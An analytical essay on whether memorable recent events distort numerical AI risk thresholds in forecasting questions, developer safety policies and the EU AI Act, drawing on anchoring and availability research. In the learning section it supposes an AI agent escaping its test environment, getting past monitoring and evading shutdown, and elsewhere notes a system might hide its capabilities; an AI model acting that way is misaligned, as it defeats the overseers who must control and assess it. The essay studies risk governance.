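# Do recent vivid cases distort the thresholds used for AI risk?

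## What threshold numbers are, and how a recent case could distort them

In AI risk, a threshold is a stated level at which a forecasting question resolves, a company must strengthen the safeguards on its models, or a law starts to apply. Forecasters, AI developers and legislators set these levels in advance, often as numbers. They have usually just lived through an event such as an accident, a pandemic or the release of a surprisingly capable model. One worry is that the latest memorable case pulls the number away from the level that the evidence as a whole supports. Whether this happens is an open question, because a recent case can also be the best evidence available.

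Forecasting questions often use death counts as thresholds. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks users of a public forecasting website for the probability that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths, at least $1 billion in damage, or both. No safeguard depends on the answer. The figure of 100 defines the event being forecast, and at one point 136 forecasters gave that event an 80% chance. If the threshold were 10 deaths, a fairly ordinary accident might resolve the question, and a policymaker would learn little about catastrophe from a high forecast. If it were a million, the question would stay unresolved through many serious accidents, and forecasters would learn nothing from them about their own accuracy. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, a draft question on the same site, lists five levels,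 from 100 deaths to 1 million, instead of choosing one.

AI developers put their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One of its thresholds is "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's arithmetic, if computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 9×. A year at double the rate contains two normal years of progress, so its scaleup is 9 × 9, or 81×.

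Once this line is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI-development activity, search the logs for security threats, and pursue ambitious security research. An outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers such models and has significant redactions. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would also have to delay development as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. A factor set too low would trigger these measures when nothing unusual was happening, and one set too high would delay them as AI-driven research produced dangerous capabilities faster than anyone could prepare for them. Acting too late is a real danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after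 it had occurred.

The exact factor has already mattered. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from Anthropic's unredacted figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's wider investigation that the company had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the policy's illustrative baseline, a factor of 1.97 means a scaleup of about 76× a year, compared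 with 81× for a factor of 2. The danger is unlikely to differ much between the two. When estimates are this close to a threshold, even a slight distortion in where it was set changes what the company has to do.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a computer performs) (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Such a model counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks (*Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that any threshold of this type can miss smaller models with harmful capabilities and can overwhelm evaluators with large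 models that have only benign ones. The European Commission can partly make up for the missed models by designating a model as a systemic risk whatever its FLOP count.

### Compute, risk and capability

The EU's 10^25 FLOP is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count these operations, and can forecast the count because large training runs are planned. Compute is used as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable, and capability is in turn used as a proxy for harm. Better algorithms make compute a less reliable proxy for capability by achieving the same ability with less compute, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends compute limits only as an initial filter.

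A risk threshold limits harm directly, in terms of its likelihood and severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a template for AI in which a developer names an amount of economic damage and caps, in percentage points, how much its system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause that damage. The Metaculus question sets only the severity part of a risk threshold, and forecasters estimate the likelihood.

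A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. One example would be the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Anthropic's doubling is also a capability threshold, though an unusual one, because it measures how fast a whole line of models improves.

Developers care about risk, but they mostly use capability thresholds because they cannot yet estimate risk well. Unlike aviation, AI has little historical data and may fail in ways nobody has seen, and its harms depend on a society that is hard to model. Evaluators can at least test what a system is able to do. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability an effective compromise because it is closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies first decide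 how much risk is too much, use that limit to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when they make decisions.

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose a developer will tolerate an increase of 10 expected deaths a year from misuse of its model, and expects 50 groups a year to attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it worked. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 10 ÷ (50 × 1,000), or 0.02 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of model skill that would raise it by that much. How many groups try, how often they succeed and how many people die are all guesses, and the developer could base any of them on a recent attack.

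Such guesses are also made early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the setting of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks, and describes a field without stable scientific consensus. With so little else to go on, people setting thresholds can be strongly influenced by one memorable case.

### Anchoring, availability and selection

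The word "bias" can cover at least three different effects that a memorable case has on people's judgment, and they act on different things.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's numerical estimates to move toward a number they considered earlier. Suppose a self-steering ferry sinks and 60 people drown. A month later, a committee has to decide how many deaths should oblige an operator to report an accident to the national regulator. The members would have said 10 if the ferry hadn't sunk, but with 60 in mind they say 40. One ferry's death toll has no bearing on where the reporting threshold should be, but experiments have found that even irrelevant numbers can shift estimates.

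Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can change a probability estimate without changing the threshold. A forecaster who has read about the ferry every day for a week might go from 60% to 75% on the Metaculus question without checking the base rate, which is how often such accidents happen per voyage, but the threshold would still be 100 deaths. Availability affects a threshold only when someone calculates the threshold from a probability, as the developer in the made-up case did. Overestimating the chance of an attack then produces a stricter limit.

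Selection occurs when a recent case determines which quantity people measure. In a discussion of *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing forecasting questions, a commenter recalled that the sudden fame of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had an effect of around $1 trillion on the technology sector, and asked whether that would count as damage. The reply was that most of the questions explicitly excluded it. Someone drafting a new question the week DeepSeek became famous might well have made lost market value the measure of disaster. Even with a carefully chosen dollar figure, the question would have measured investors' reactions rather than accidents.

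Selection is the hardest of the three to notice, because the number may be sensible for the quantity it measures. The word "twice", for example, can hide a change of quantity. AP (2026) reported an outside analysis that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's own threshold also uses a factor of 2, but it compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. One claim could therefore be true while the other was false.

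Each effect also needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a random number raises people's estimates is evidence of anchoring, but it gives no reason to think that legislators count FLOP because of a recent model, or that forecasters overestimate the chance of an accident they saw on the news.

### Four signs of distortion

Call the event, model or period from which a threshold takes its number, or with which people compare it, the reference case. Distortion is then a shift in a threshold larger than, or different from, what the information in the reference case justifies. On this definition a case may move a threshold a long way without distorting it. Four signs would point to distortion:

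1. The threshold matches a feature of one recent case.
2. Its authors give no independent derivation, meaning a route to the number that somebody could follow without knowing the case.
3. The shift exceeds what the case justifies.
4. A different recent case would have produced a different number.

Anthropic's policy defines one of its thresholds by comparison with a recent case. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The newer policy lowered the threshold but kept COVID-19 as the comparison.

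The prediction-market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also sets its threshold at $1 billion or 100 lives, but its author gives a derivation. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. Anyone can check this calculation, and it doesn't depend on any particular accident. However, it only links the two figures and doesn't explain why the threshold should be $1 billion rather than $100 million. A missing derivation is also not strong evidence of distortion, because people often have reasons they don't publish.

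Applying the third sign requires some idea of what the case does justify. In the ferry example, suppose that 1,000 ferries have run for twenty years with two sinkings, each of which killed 60 people. That is 6 expected deaths a year, so a regulator who tolerates 12 would allow a fleet of 2,000. In the twenty-first year a third ferry sinks, again killing 60 people. The record is now three sinkings in 21 years, or about 8.6 expected deaths a year, and the permitted fleet should fall to 1,400. A regulator who cuts it to 200 has gone well beyond what the count supports, but might have a good reason. If investigators traced the sinking to new software on every ferry, the first twenty years would be a poor guide to future risk. AI changes fast enough that something similar could be true of almost any recent case, which makes the third sign difficult to apply.

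The fourth sign is a counterfactual, so it can't be checked directly, but experimenters can give different cases to different people, and historians can compare drafters who wrote after different events. The comparison is fair only if the cases are equally informative, because different information ought to produce a different number. Suppose the last pandemic before Anthropic wrote its policy had been the 2009 swine flu, which killed far fewer people than COVID-19. If Anthropic would then have written "comparable to or worse than swine flu", the threshold would have been much lower with no change in what an engineered pathogen could do. If Anthropic would have settled on millions of deaths anyway, COVID-19 is only a familiar name for a level it had other reasons to choose.

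A match between a threshold and a recent case does not, on its own, prove that the case determined the threshold's level. Drafters may settle the level first and then express it using a familiar event as a convenient unit. Round numbers such as 100 can also match a recent case by accident, especially when there are many cases to compare. Some thresholds are supposed to resemble recent models. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the compute limit when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* legislators call the figure an "initial threshold" and expect it to change with technology. A threshold defined as a doubling also needs a baseline, and an earlier wording that Anthropic later clarified took its baseline from the years 2018 to 2024.

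Drafters like familiar yardsticks, so a threshold can match a recent case even if the case did not distort it. Suppose a match would occur 90% of the time with distortion and 60% of the time without it. Someone who found a match should then raise their estimate of the chance of distortion only from 50% to 60%. Good evidence for the fourth sign would raise it much further, because a threshold that rested on a sound independent derivation would not have changed when the case did.

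## Three accounts of where the numbers come from

In the earlier ferry example, a committee set its reporting threshold at 40 deaths just after a sinking that killed 60 people. Having the figure of 60 in mind may have led its members to choose a higher number. They may have learned something from the sinking that justifies 40. Or they may have wanted a high number all along, because most local operators run boats that carry 30 people and would never have to report anything. Nobody could tell from the number alone which of these explanations is correct.

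There are three possible explanations for any AI threshold that resembles a recent case. On the distortion account, a memorable event moves the number away from what the evidence supports. On the learning account, severe AI harms are so rare that every incident is valuable evidence, and thresholds should change when one occurs. On the bargaining account, people choose a number because it covers the right firms, is easy to measure, costs little or wins votes, and then cite the recent case to justify it.

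Nobody seems to have made the full argument for the distortion account of AI thresholds. That would require tracing a particular event's influence on the people who wrote a threshold and showing that it led them to a number the evidence doesn't support. Legal scholars have described how events influence regulation, mostly with environmental examples, and AI researchers have complained that the numbers lack good reasons. The distortion account has to be pieced together from these two bodies of work.

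### Distortion

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the most detailed description of how an event can lead to bad regulation. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which people voice a fear, the danger becomes easier to call to mind and therefore seems more plausible, and more people then voice the fear.

A cascade usually starts when a striking event alarms a few people and they say so. Others who know little about the danger treat this alarm as information. If Ann, Ben and Carl all think a waste dump is causing cancer, Dora may conclude that her friends can't all be wrong. But suppose Carl privately doubts the story and goes along with it so that nobody thinks him callous. Dora can't see his doubts, so she counts him as a third alarmed friend and becomes alarmed herself. An honest answer from Carl would have reassured her. The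 remaining sceptics hear fewer and fewer doubts and begin to wonder what they have missed.

Some activists, companies and officials deliberately encourage this process by publicising the cases that best serve their cause, often sincerely. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. Politicians then respond to what voters appear to believe. This can happen without anyone being foolish, since it is sensible to learn from others and to care about one's reputation. But Dora counts three statements as three pieces of evidence, when all of them may come from one newspaper story.

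Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. A neighbourhood grew up around the canal, which overflowed in 1976. In early 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but reported that they were not threatening. Local newspapers still ran frightening stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs went door to door organising protests. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

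In 1980 the *New York Times* put on its front page a leaked study, not yet peer-reviewed, that had found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited the study. An expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its conclusion had no visible influence on what followed. Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

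Love Canal is good evidence that one memorable place can help bring about a national law, but weaker evidence about how the numbers in that law are chosen. Newspapers had reported dioxin at 250 to 5,000 times the level the EPA considered safe. Kuran and Sunstein write that such figures "must have compounded" the bias from anchoring, but they did not measure it. Even if they are right, a greater sense of danger doesn't explain why Congress chose $1.6 billion rather than $800 million or $3 billion. A cascade can explain why a threshold exists much more easily than why it was set at a particular level.

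The theory does bear on levels in one way, because the same facts can sustain very different beliefs, depending on which cascade happens to start. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which the French widely accepted and many Americans feared. If beliefs about a risk depend this much on chance, any threshold calculated from them may too. A country whose first AI scare involved a pathogen might set strict limits on biology and loose ones on hacking, while a neighbour with the same evidence but a different first scare might do the reverse.

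Kuran and Sunstein claim that memorable events sometimes distort regulation. They picked their main cases as examples of harmful overreaction, so the cases can't show how often memorable events have that effect. They even admit to exploiting their readers' own reliance on availability. They also think that a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, or can leave people unconcerned about a serious danger.

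Researchers also dispute what counts as distortion. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein's approach to risk overlooks regulation's role in endorsing contested cultural visions. If they are right, voters who demand a strict limit after an accident may have judged the odds accurately and may be expressing what kind of society they want.

A frightening case can also affect a person without the influence of a crowd. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people tend to disregard how unlikely a risk is when it stirs strong emotions. In one experiment, people wanted about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. In another, people who had read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove the risk when it was ten times as large.

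Probability neglect could distort a threshold calculated from expected harm. The developer in the earlier example expected 50 groups to attempt an attack, so its model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points. If better intelligence showed that only 5 groups would try, the limit should loosen to 0.2 percentage points, but staff who had a recent attack in mind might keep it at 0.02. Laws can go wrong in a similar way. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the legal system often responds to probability neglect with regulation that may be unjustified.

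Political scientists study the effect of disasters on government under the broader term "focusing events". Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), described these as sudden, rare and harmful events, such as earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event pushes a problem up the political agenda and gives an opening to groups that already wanted change. This is a claim about attention, so a legislature that takes up a neglected problem after a disaster may still choose a sensible number. Birkland's later work treats disasters partly as occasions for learning.

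AI researchers add a separate point to the distortion account, that the existing numbers have a weak basis. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write that companies produced theirs "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) draws the line for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs to society, and calls this line "somewhat arbitrary". The two figures are consistent at $10 million a death, the same rate as in the prediction-market question, but that doesn't explain why the line is set at that level.

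Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, makes a similar complaint about the first version of Anthropic's policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asks why such a threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and finds no rigorous justification for either.

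None of these critics traces a number to a recent event. Their complaint still matters to the distortion account, because if a recent case did move such a number, nobody would have a calculation to correct it with.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal model of the problem for AI. In this proposal, one group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. Multiplying the two estimates gives the scenario's expected loss. A regulator adds up these losses and prohibits or delays AI if the total passes a fixed limit, called a "red line" in the paper.

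Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths a year and known risks account for 600. A new scenario describes an engineered pathogen that kills a million people. If its true chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, it adds 100 expected deaths, and the total of 700 stays under the limit. If frightened underwriters estimate 1 in 1,000 instead, it adds 1,000, and the regulator mistakenly stops the technology because the total of 1,600 exceeds the limit. In the model, such mistakes are more likely in the early rounds, when each new scenario carries more weight. Calm underwriters can prevent them, so Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the scenarios and estimate their odds.

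The frightening scenario in the model is imaginary, whereas the distortion account concerns recent events. The model also keeps the threshold fixed and places the error in the estimate that the regulator compares with it. The arithmetic would be the same if a real incident had frightened the underwriters, but Carpenter and colleagues call this part of their work a first cut and take no position on whether those who warn of AI catastrophe are exaggerating.

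### Learning

On the learning account, a developer should not wait for a long record of AI catastrophes before adjusting its thresholds. Incidents and near misses are among the few observations anyone has of how AI systems fail outside a laboratory, and on this view a developer would be negligent to ignore them in its framework.

Safety engineers have worked out this argument most fully for nuclear power. They call an event an accident precursor if it completes part of the chain that leads to a serious accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misled by an instrument reading cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later a very similar sequence at Three Mile Island ended in a partial meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now examines incidents at reactors and calculates how likely each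 one was to lead to core damage.

Analysts can use near misses to estimate the rate of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose an AI agent can cause a catastrophe only if it leaves its test environment, gets past the company's monitoring, and then evades the staff who try to shut it down. Over ten years, agents have left the test environment 40 times and got past the monitoring in 8 of those cases, and the staff stopped all 8. That makes 0.8 serious near misses a year. If engineers judge that the staff would fail one time in twenty, the expected rate is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04 catastrophes a year (one every 25 years), whereas a simple count of catastrophes would put the rate at zero.

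The one-in-twenty figure is still a judgment, but it is easier to test than a guess about catastrophe because the company can run drills. A ninth near miss next month would raise the estimate and might be a good reason to tighten a threshold. An engineer could learn as much from a near miss recorded only in a log file as from one that made the news.

In the AI literature, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* comes closest to the learning account. It recommends that companies treat their frameworks as "living documents" and revise them regularly in light of new scientific findings and lessons from earlier use. It doesn't specify how much one incident should change a number.

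People may learn from a case that accidents are more frequent or more deadly than they thought, but they can't learn from it how many deaths are tolerable. In the ferry example, the third sinking justified a smaller fleet, but the regulator's limit of 12 expected deaths a year stayed the same. If the regulator had also lowered that limit, learning about ferries wouldn't explain the change, though a considered change in values might. The learning account therefore explains capability and compute thresholds, which depend on estimates of what models can do, better than it explains a death count that defines a catastrophe.

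Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI companies can rely on improving their safety practices gradually, accident by accident, as older high-risk industries did. Some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. A system might also hide what it can do, which would make a clean record falsely reassuring. Competition may push companies to value speed over safety. These are good reasons not to wait for accidents, but they don't count against using the incidents that do occur. If anything, they make near misses more valuable.

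Learning from past cases has its own bias, which leads people to underestimate risk rather than overestimate it as they might after a scare. Carpenter and colleagues model what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. In their model, an analyst who relies on history notices an imaginable but unprecedented type of catastrophe only with some probability π. If such a catastrophe would happen λ times a year and do harm ξ each time, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For a $500 billion catastrophe that happens once a century, and that the analyst has a one-in-five chance of noticing, the shortfall is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500 billion, or $4 billion a year. A committee that has seen only small AI accidents could set its thresholds too loosely for this reason.

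The latest model is informative, but using it as a baseline can mislead in the same direction. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers often measure a system's added risk against their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, every step looks small, but after 20 releases the risk can reach nearly seven times its starting level.

### Scope and bargaining

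On the bargaining account, practical and political requirements determine the threshold, and legislators use the recent case to introduce the bill rather than to choose the number. The law must cover the companies that legislators are worried about, preferably without covering university laboratories. Inspectors must be able to measure the quantity, companies must be able to afford the safeguards, and a majority must vote for the bill.

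These motives can be respectable. A legislator who counts FLOP because developers can count it too has not misjudged any danger. Suppose a legislature wants to cover the five largest AI developers and spare the rest. The fifth largest has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the sixth with 2 × 10^25. Any limit between the two will do, and the drafters choose 5 × 10^25. Their limit is close to recent models because those are the models they had to sort. If the sixth company had trained a much larger model, they would have chosen a higher limit. The limit would therefore change with the latest case, which is one sign of distortion, even though no one was biased.

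Economists have a less charitable version, the capture theory of regulation. As Kuran and Sunstein summarise it, the outcome depends on the relative strength of competing interest groups, measured for instance by the money they can raise and the votes they can deliver. Kuran and Sunstein accept that strength matters but say it need not decide the outcome. A weaker group can win if it times its campaign well and starts a cascade, and afterwards it will seem to have been powerful all along.

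Kuran and Sunstein's own account of Love Canal includes much political bargaining. EPA staff had been drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the news stories of 1978. The governor who relocated the families was seeking re-election. In 1980 he obtained $15 million in federal assistance towards buying residents' homes, when President Carter needed his support for the Democratic nomination. Kuran and Sunstein still consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage, and they may be right. But if EPA staff had already worked out what they wanted, Love Canal may have affected the law's timing more than its content.

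Several AI researchers describe parts of the bargaining account, mostly as a danger. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could argue for a higher fatality threshold so that its system falls into a lower risk level and avoids stricter rules. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may game the definitions and thresholds of a classification scheme to reduce their regulatory burden. Anterola and colleagues write that when one company adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards, others face pressure to match it. None of them shows a company choosing a particular number for these reasons.

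Setting the threshold before estimating the risk can limit this kind of bargaining. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a method in which a developer defines its risk threshold before anyone estimates how much risk a particular model would add. A developer that already knew the estimate could set the threshold just above it.

The weakness of the bargaining account is that almost any number suits somebody, so an observer can attribute a high threshold to industry and a low one to activists. Good evidence would have to come from the drafting record. For example, if a company asked in January for a limit of 50 deaths, and an accident in March killed 48 people, the company didn't get its number from the accident.

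Forecasting questions are useful here because their writers have much less to bargain over. They need a number that forecasters can check, but they don't need a majority of legislators to accept it. If the death counts in these questions still followed recent accidents, bargaining would be a poor explanation.

### Where the accounts part

All three accounts can be partly true of the same threshold. Lobbyists might settle which companies a law covers, the drafters might learn from an incident which ability to worry about, and a memorable death toll might then influence the exact figure. But the accounts lead to different expectations on four points.

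| Question | Distortion | Learning | Scope and bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anchoring affect informed people? | Yes, even when they have relevant evidence | Little, once they have relevant evidence | Possibly, but interests settle the final number |
| Do people give one case too much weight? | Yes, especially a vivid one | No, the weight matches the information | In their speeches, but not in the number |
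| Do revisions follow incidents? | Yes, mainly the famous ones | Yes, the informative ones, however obscure | In timing only; the content follows costs, competitors and votes |
| Do people correct bad numbers? | Slowly, because the fear outlasts the evidence | Yes, in both directions and with reasons | When the number burdens someone with influence |

Specialists write most AI thresholds, so whether expertise protects people from anchoring matters greatly. If it does, the distortion account loses its simplest mechanism. The reputational part of a cascade could still distort thresholds, because it can affect people who know better. An official who thinks a danger is trivial may support a strict limit in case the public later decides otherwise, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. If experts do anchor, that would count against the learning account but not against bargaining,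 because a negotiator can use an anchor deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein observe that all jurors hear the plaintiff's request for damages and so start from the same number. A lobbyist who is first to propose a limit may gain a similar advantage.

How much weight a single case deserves is hard to judge, so a simpler test of overweighting is to compare two equally informative cases, one vivid and one dull. The vivid case will move the threshold further if the distortion account is right, while both will move it equally if the learning account is right. If the bargaining account is right, the vivid case will appear in more speeches, but neither will move the threshold much.

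Under all three accounts, some revisions will come soon after an incident, so that timing is a poor way to tell the accounts apart. An informative near miss that no newspaper covered is a better test, because a company that is learning should respond to it and one that responds only to scares probably won't. A revision suggests bargaining if it comes just before the company's next model would cross a threshold and there is no new evidence about the danger.

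Whether a revision tightens or loosens a commitment also helps identify its cause. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Frightening incidents should tighten thresholds, so a scare is an unlikely cause. Bargaining would explain the weakening, but so might learning that a danger was smaller than people had thought. Stelling and colleagues point out that without published change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

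Love Canal suggests that corrections can be slow. In 1987, years after scientists had discredited the most alarming studies, the EPA found that Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. Kuran and Sunstein propose shielding civil servants from public pressure and subjecting regulation to peer review and cost-benefit analysis. That would help if the errors came mostly from the public, but Viscusi and Gayer argue from policy examples that government policies suffer from behavioural and political biases too. Officials might therefore keep a bad number without any outside pressure.

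If the learning account is right, we would expect companies and legislators to loosen thresholds that prove too strict about as readily as they tighten those that prove too loose. If the distortion account is right, we would expect a threshold set after a scare to stay strict long after the evidence for it has gone. If nearly every correction suited the companies that had to comply, bargaining would be the most natural explanation.

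## Does anchoring persist when people have expertise and relevant evidence?

The people who write AI thresholds usually know the subject and have some relevant evidence, and either advantage might protect them from anchoring on a memorable number. Psychologists have run anchoring experiments for fifty years, some with professionals. Few of these experiments resemble a committee setting a threshold after an accident, so applying them to AI takes some care.

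### The standard experiment

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than this number, then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25% for groups that started from 10 and 45% for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

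People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then raised their estimate too little from there.

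In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman argue that adjusting too little from a starting estimate makes people underestimate how often complex systems fail. Suppose an AI company has ten independent safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 40%, but someone who starts from 5% and adjusts too little might say 15%. Anchoring can therefore make a threshold too loose, even when nobody has a recent accident in mind.

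*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) introduced a standard way to measure anchoring. One group first answers without an anchor. Researchers use the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors, and give one anchor to each of two new groups. The anchoring index is the difference between the new groups' median answers divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors.

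Suppose two committees must decide how many deaths make an AI accident a catastrophe. One first discusses whether the number should be above or below 10, and its members' median answer is 60. The other first discusses whether it should be above or below 1,000, and its members' median answer is 456. The anchoring index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors: (456 − 60) ÷ (1,000 − 10), or 0.4.

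This version of the index works badly for numbers that range from tens to millions, because the larger answer dominates it. If the first committee had said 12 instead of 60, it would have stayed very close to its anchor, but the index would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.45. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a study of AI models, takes logarithms of all four numbers first. With logarithms, the index is 0.44 for an answer of 60 and 0.79 for an answer of 12. This suits death thresholds better because people tend to compare them by ratio.

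### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results from the anchoring literature, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means about 80% of people who see the low anchor answer below the average for people who see the high one.

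Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias of this kind. The average anchoring effect was still large after they corrected for it, but the results varied greatly. About 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how strongly any particular committee would anchor.

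The anchoring effect shrank or vanished when the anchor number was random, when it came from a different dimension (such as a weight before a question about height), or when people came across it without comparing it with the answer. It was also weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate or researchers used a technique to reduce bias.

These conditions matter for the ferry committee, which set its reporting threshold soon after a sinking that killed 60 people. A death toll in the news is an incidental number until somebody asks whether the threshold should be higher or lower than 60. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a blog about replication in psychology, concludes that the evidence for anchoring on incidental numbers doesn't hold up, and notes that Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020. The death toll might therefore not anchor members who had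 only read about the sinking, but it might anchor those who had debated a draft containing that number. It is also unlikely to anchor a compute threshold, because FLOP and deaths measure different things.

A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once, so it can't easily show which difference caused a weaker effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested several of these differences in a study of 1,968 people, with the plan registered before data collection. People anchored more when they had to keep something else in mind and when the anchor was more extreme. They anchored less after a debiasing intervention and when the anchor was less informative about the answer. Incentives made little or no difference, contrary to the meta-analysis.

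People who felt they knew more about the subject also anchored less. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so these people may have differed in other ways. But *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, also found weaker effects with greater knowledge. Still, knowledge doesn't seem to eliminate anchoring. The experiments in *What have I just done?* found that anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour, which they should know better than anyone.

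Many anchoring experiments have been too small to measure the effect well. Suppose an anchor raises people's bids for a product by 5%, but an experiment is so small that only an increase above 20% counts as statistically significant. Most runs of the experiment will find no significant increase. Any run that does will exaggerate the effect at least fourfold, and journals are most likely to publish those runs.

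Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that designs in this literature routinely have less than a 30% chance of detecting the effect they look for. They repeated a study in which an anchor had raised bids by 31%, using a design with a 96% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 46% in the original. The increase was 3.4%, with a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%, so the anchor may have had no effect. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, also found a smaller effect than the early experiments had reported.

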